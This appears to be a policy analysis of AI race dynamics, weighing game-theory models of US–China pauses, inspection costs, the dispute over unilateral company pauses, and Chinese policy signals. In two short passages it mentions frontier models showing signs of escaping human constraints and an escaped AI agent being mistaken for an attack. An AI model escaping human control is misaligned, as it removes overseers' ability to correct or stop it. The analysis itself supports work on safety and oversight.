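*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models governments directly, as two countries that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. The paper bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers and assumes no such risk if a pausing country wins.

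A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at lower values it shares some of the benefits. The paper's formulas give these boundaries for two equally capable countries:

| Case | Both race if C is below | Either outcome is stable | Both pause, whatever the other does, if C is above |
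|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable race | 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable race | 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 0.3, fairly predictable race | 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | 5.9 |

If a government thinks losing control of AI would be only about as bad as winning would be good, it falls in the top row and races. If it thinks human extinction is possible, C could be far above 9, and then pausing is best even if the rival races. In the wide middle range, each country will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence favors pausing, because it makes a sprint less likely to decide the winner.

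Suppose the countries are unequal, and the leader would win a fairly predictable race 95% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses whatever the weaker country does, but the weaker country keeps racing unless C is above 3.9, more than twice the boundary for equal countries. Racing while the leader pauses raises the weaker country's chance of winning from 5% to 19%, and it adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe because the weaker country will probably lose anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion", and it comes close to what American opponents of a pause expect from China.

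Governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing stronger. They cite the warnings that leading researchers signed in 2023 and 2025, the AI safety institutes that governments then set up, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. Most of their evidence is American or European, so it reveals little about what China's leaders believe. The model is also limited because each country chooses only once and cannot catch a rival cheating and respond.

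### What checking would have to achieve

Gan had earlier found that one company's restraint achieves less than a third of what a common rule would. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds inspection to the analysis. It covers a leading country and a follower six months behind, starting with the case where the leader stops alone.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. The less there is left to learn, the less the second source helps. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning. If a stays constant, it catches a leader that has stopped after

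ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

In Gan's main example, learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. Gan chose the inputs to produce the 12-month figure, following a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the 81% depends on that guess and does not measure how much China copies. A leader that slows down without stopping never loses its place if it keeps moving at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone.

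For a joint or one-sided pause spent on safety research, Gan calculates these chances of a catastrophe anywhere:

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

For the first 12 months, it hardly matters whether the follower joins the pause. An agreement mainly helps by letting the pause continue after that without the leader losing its place. All of these figures rest on the very hopeful assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from both countries' AI, for example by building strong defences. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

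The design of one-sided restraint can matter more than its length. One rule Gan tests makes researchers work with an older model, much like Amodei's waiting period. Under this rule, the danger from the leader's own AI falls from 75% to 68%, but the danger to the world rises from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when the less careful follower can catch up by building a very capable system of its own. If the leader instead puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the danger to the world falls to 41%. These results depend on invented inputs, but a government considering a waiting period should check whether they hold with different ones.

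An agreement to pause has to survive the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example each country's payoffs, before the cost of inspections, are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, and both end up with 1.0. With inspections, a country caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival starts racing again, and one that escapes gets 3.2. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay as long as

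2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

so p has to be at least 32%. This is surprisingly low. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and few governments would be comfortable with that. To cut the chance of success to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much inspection, which in this example costs more than they gain from the agreement.

Inspectors also have less time as the pause goes on. Both countries' AI stands still, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret project started later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. After about 19 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and the agreement stops working, because enough inspection to deter cheating then costs more than either country is willing to pay. If inspection cost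 half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. If both countries also carry out the same safety research and let each other check it, the agreement lasts about 25 months.

If the countries' compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only 11 months. An agreement that also limited new chips would therefore last longer, but it would require much more from both countries and from the companies that sell the chips.

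Gan's conclusion about very high risks differs from Fudenberg and Koh's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slower pace more reliably as the danger grows, because cheating would endanger their own profits. In Gan's model, governments care so much about controlling the future that they may cheat anyway. If a race is nearly suicidal, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and the rival knows this, so it has less to fear from cheating. At the 80% risk in Gan's main scenario, the agreement works only from about month 6, when safety research has made a race more survivable, until about month 10. Whether extreme danger helps an agreement therefore depends on whether leaders fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.

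### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, people who all take the danger seriously disagreed about whether a company should stop before any agreement exists. Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* called the position it opposed "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, companies that care about alignment must stop regardless of what their rivals do. Employees who care should quit, even if they work on safety, and countries that care should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect China to keep racing.

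Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it will probably fail and that much of humanity's chance then lies in Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of Plan C, careful companies widen their lead over careless ones. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe, which they release at the last moment before the others catch up. Alexander thinks a careful company that stops today gives up the lead it would need for this plan, and may make a global pause less likely.

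Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander with an economic argument. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so an early pause would use up the lead too soon. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this did not affect the views in it. The argument about leads is consistent with the race models, in which a close follower makes the leader less careful.

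Irving thinks Alexander's case works only against a badly designed pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped frontier training, or all research on new capabilities. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It then offers to refine the definition with anyone who wants to join. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training. Lifland proposes the same approach for a whole country.

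A conditional pause answers Decker's objection fairly well, because a company that resumes after a few weeks keeps most of its lead. But as Irving concedes, it is hard to tell whether such a pause has worked. The kind of follower Fudenberg and Koh describe would keep racing until it caught up, so a short pause might end before a willing rival had reason to stop. Rivals could reduce this problem by saying publicly what they would do once they caught up, and by letting outsiders check.

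Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that many actions help both plans. He also expects moderate forms of stopping alone to improve the chances even under Plan C, though he is unsure. Buterin objects that each side thinks it is the good one. His objection rests on the moral rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Plan C fails this test because a Chinese company could adopt it word for word.

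Much of the rest of the dispute is about facts:

- **How long safety takes.** Plan C gives careful companies a few months to make a superintelligent system safe. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, a company loses little by giving its lead up.
- **Whether racing helps the followers.** Because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, a company that races to build a lead also speeds up the competitors it is trying to escape, unless it keeps its best models private.
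- **Whether careful companies would stop when the time came.** In a reply quoted by Pace, Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives another reason for doubt, since firms that have run too far ahead of safety prefer to keep going. Plan C waits until just about that point.
- **Whether others follow.** Altman matched Amodei's commitments within a day in September. But Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI stopped some of its training in August. Two cases are too few to settle anything, and a promise costs much less than a halt.

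This evidence supports a short conditional pause better than a permanent stop. A company that paused for a month would learn something about its rivals and could still carry out Plan C afterwards. Alexander's objection is much stronger against a company that permanently closes its frontier research, unless it has good reason to think Plan C would fail anyway.

### What China has said and done

China is unlikely to match an American slowdown unless its leaders believe that the danger is real and that the Americans mean it. Convincing them of the second will be hard. The Chinese experts whom Qi quoted in *Global Times* in September saw both American positions, for and against slowing down, as ways of keeping China behind. They had some reason to think so. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence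 first, and Amodei combines his slowdown with tighter controls on chips. A Chinese official could easily read this as a plan to slow China down more than the United States.

There is more evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The party uses the journal to tell officials how to think about an issue, so the essay may matter more than another warning from a scientist, but it does not commit China to slowing down.

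Also in November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could delay Chinese developers somewhat, but nothing announced so far limits how fast a company may train its next model.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win, since each side would treat the other's precautions as a threat. The three risks they identify are that a rival overtakes the United States, the race leads to war, and humanity loses control of AI. They recommend that Washington work on safety both alone and with others.

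Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. But if Beijing put reaching superintelligence first above all its other aims, it would presumably have let in the H200 chips it has left waiting in Hong Kong. China seems to be building AI quickly and for several purposes at once, while severely short of chips.

China's chip shortage limits how much it could speed up during an American pause. It could move chips from serving customers to research, or pool them in one project, but it could not quickly obtain many more. If the pause were short, Chinese developers would most likely carry on much as before.

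Talks have achieved little so far. Before the September summit between Trump and Xi, experts told Forlini not to expect an agreement to slow down, and none had been reached by early December. By then the White House had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, though it would not slow development. It would also give officials on both sides some practice in sharing awkward information, which any inspection scheme would require.

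### Why having few builders both helps and hurts

Only two countries have models near the frontier, which makes an agreement much easier to reach. Suppose each country in an agreement has a 90% chance of keeping to it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 81% with two countries, 59% with five, and 35% with ten. Each country also has to watch every other, so two countries need two sets of inspections and five need twenty. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a stable moratorium harder to achieve, but have not modelled this.

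Restraint is easier to check because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and then look for any that go missing. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware, keep the supply chain concentrated, and invest in chip monitoring. It also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. None of these measures requires anyone to stop developing AI, and they would make a later agreement quicker to set up.

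The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that under a mutual pause, both countries could keep running the AI that people already use. That makes a pause much less expensive, but the chips that run existing models can also train new ones, so inspectors would have to find the chips and see what they were doing.

The United States and China could also hold back everyone else. Together they host about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022 and have influence over most of the supply chain. If they agreed, they could refuse chips to any third country that tried to exploit the pause. An American developer trying to escape the pause would have even fewer places to go than it has today.

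This advantage will shrink if frontier AI needs less hardware. The compute needed for a fixed capability has been falling nearly threefold a year. At that rate, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 12,000 in two years, which a government could hide in a much smaller building. A new Chinese supply of advanced chips would have a similar effect, because inspectors could no longer rely on factories in Taiwan.

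Having only two builders also makes cheating more rewarding, since whoever cheats gets ahead of its only serious rival. The problem is worst when the two are close. In Gan's main example, the follower has much less compute than the leader and needs 12 months to catch up in secret. If it had as much compute as the leader and were still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much inspection, and the agreement could not start at the cost Gan originally assumed, though it could at half that cost.

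If the two countries were exactly level, a country that cheated would be ahead from the first day, so an agreement could work only if a small lead were not worth much. If a lead became decisive only when it equaled a year of full-speed progress, the agreement would hold for about 12 months, compared with 19 in the main example. If six months' progress were enough, the agreement would never start.

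American export controls therefore both help and hurt the chances of an agreement. By keeping China short of chips, they give the United States more time to notice and respond to a secret Chinese project. But they also keep China like Roussel and colleagues' weaker country, which has less to lose by gambling, and they strengthen the suspicion that American talk of safety is really about containment. Washington might have to relax the controls somewhat to get an agreement, and would then need better inspections because it would have less time to respond to a secret project.

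The United States could also cheat more easily, because a secret American project would start several months ahead and with most of the world's compute, while China has a tenth. China would want early warning of such a project and could hardly rely on American companies' own reports. An agreement that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would therefore have to let Chinese inspectors, or others Beijing trusts, into far more American ones.
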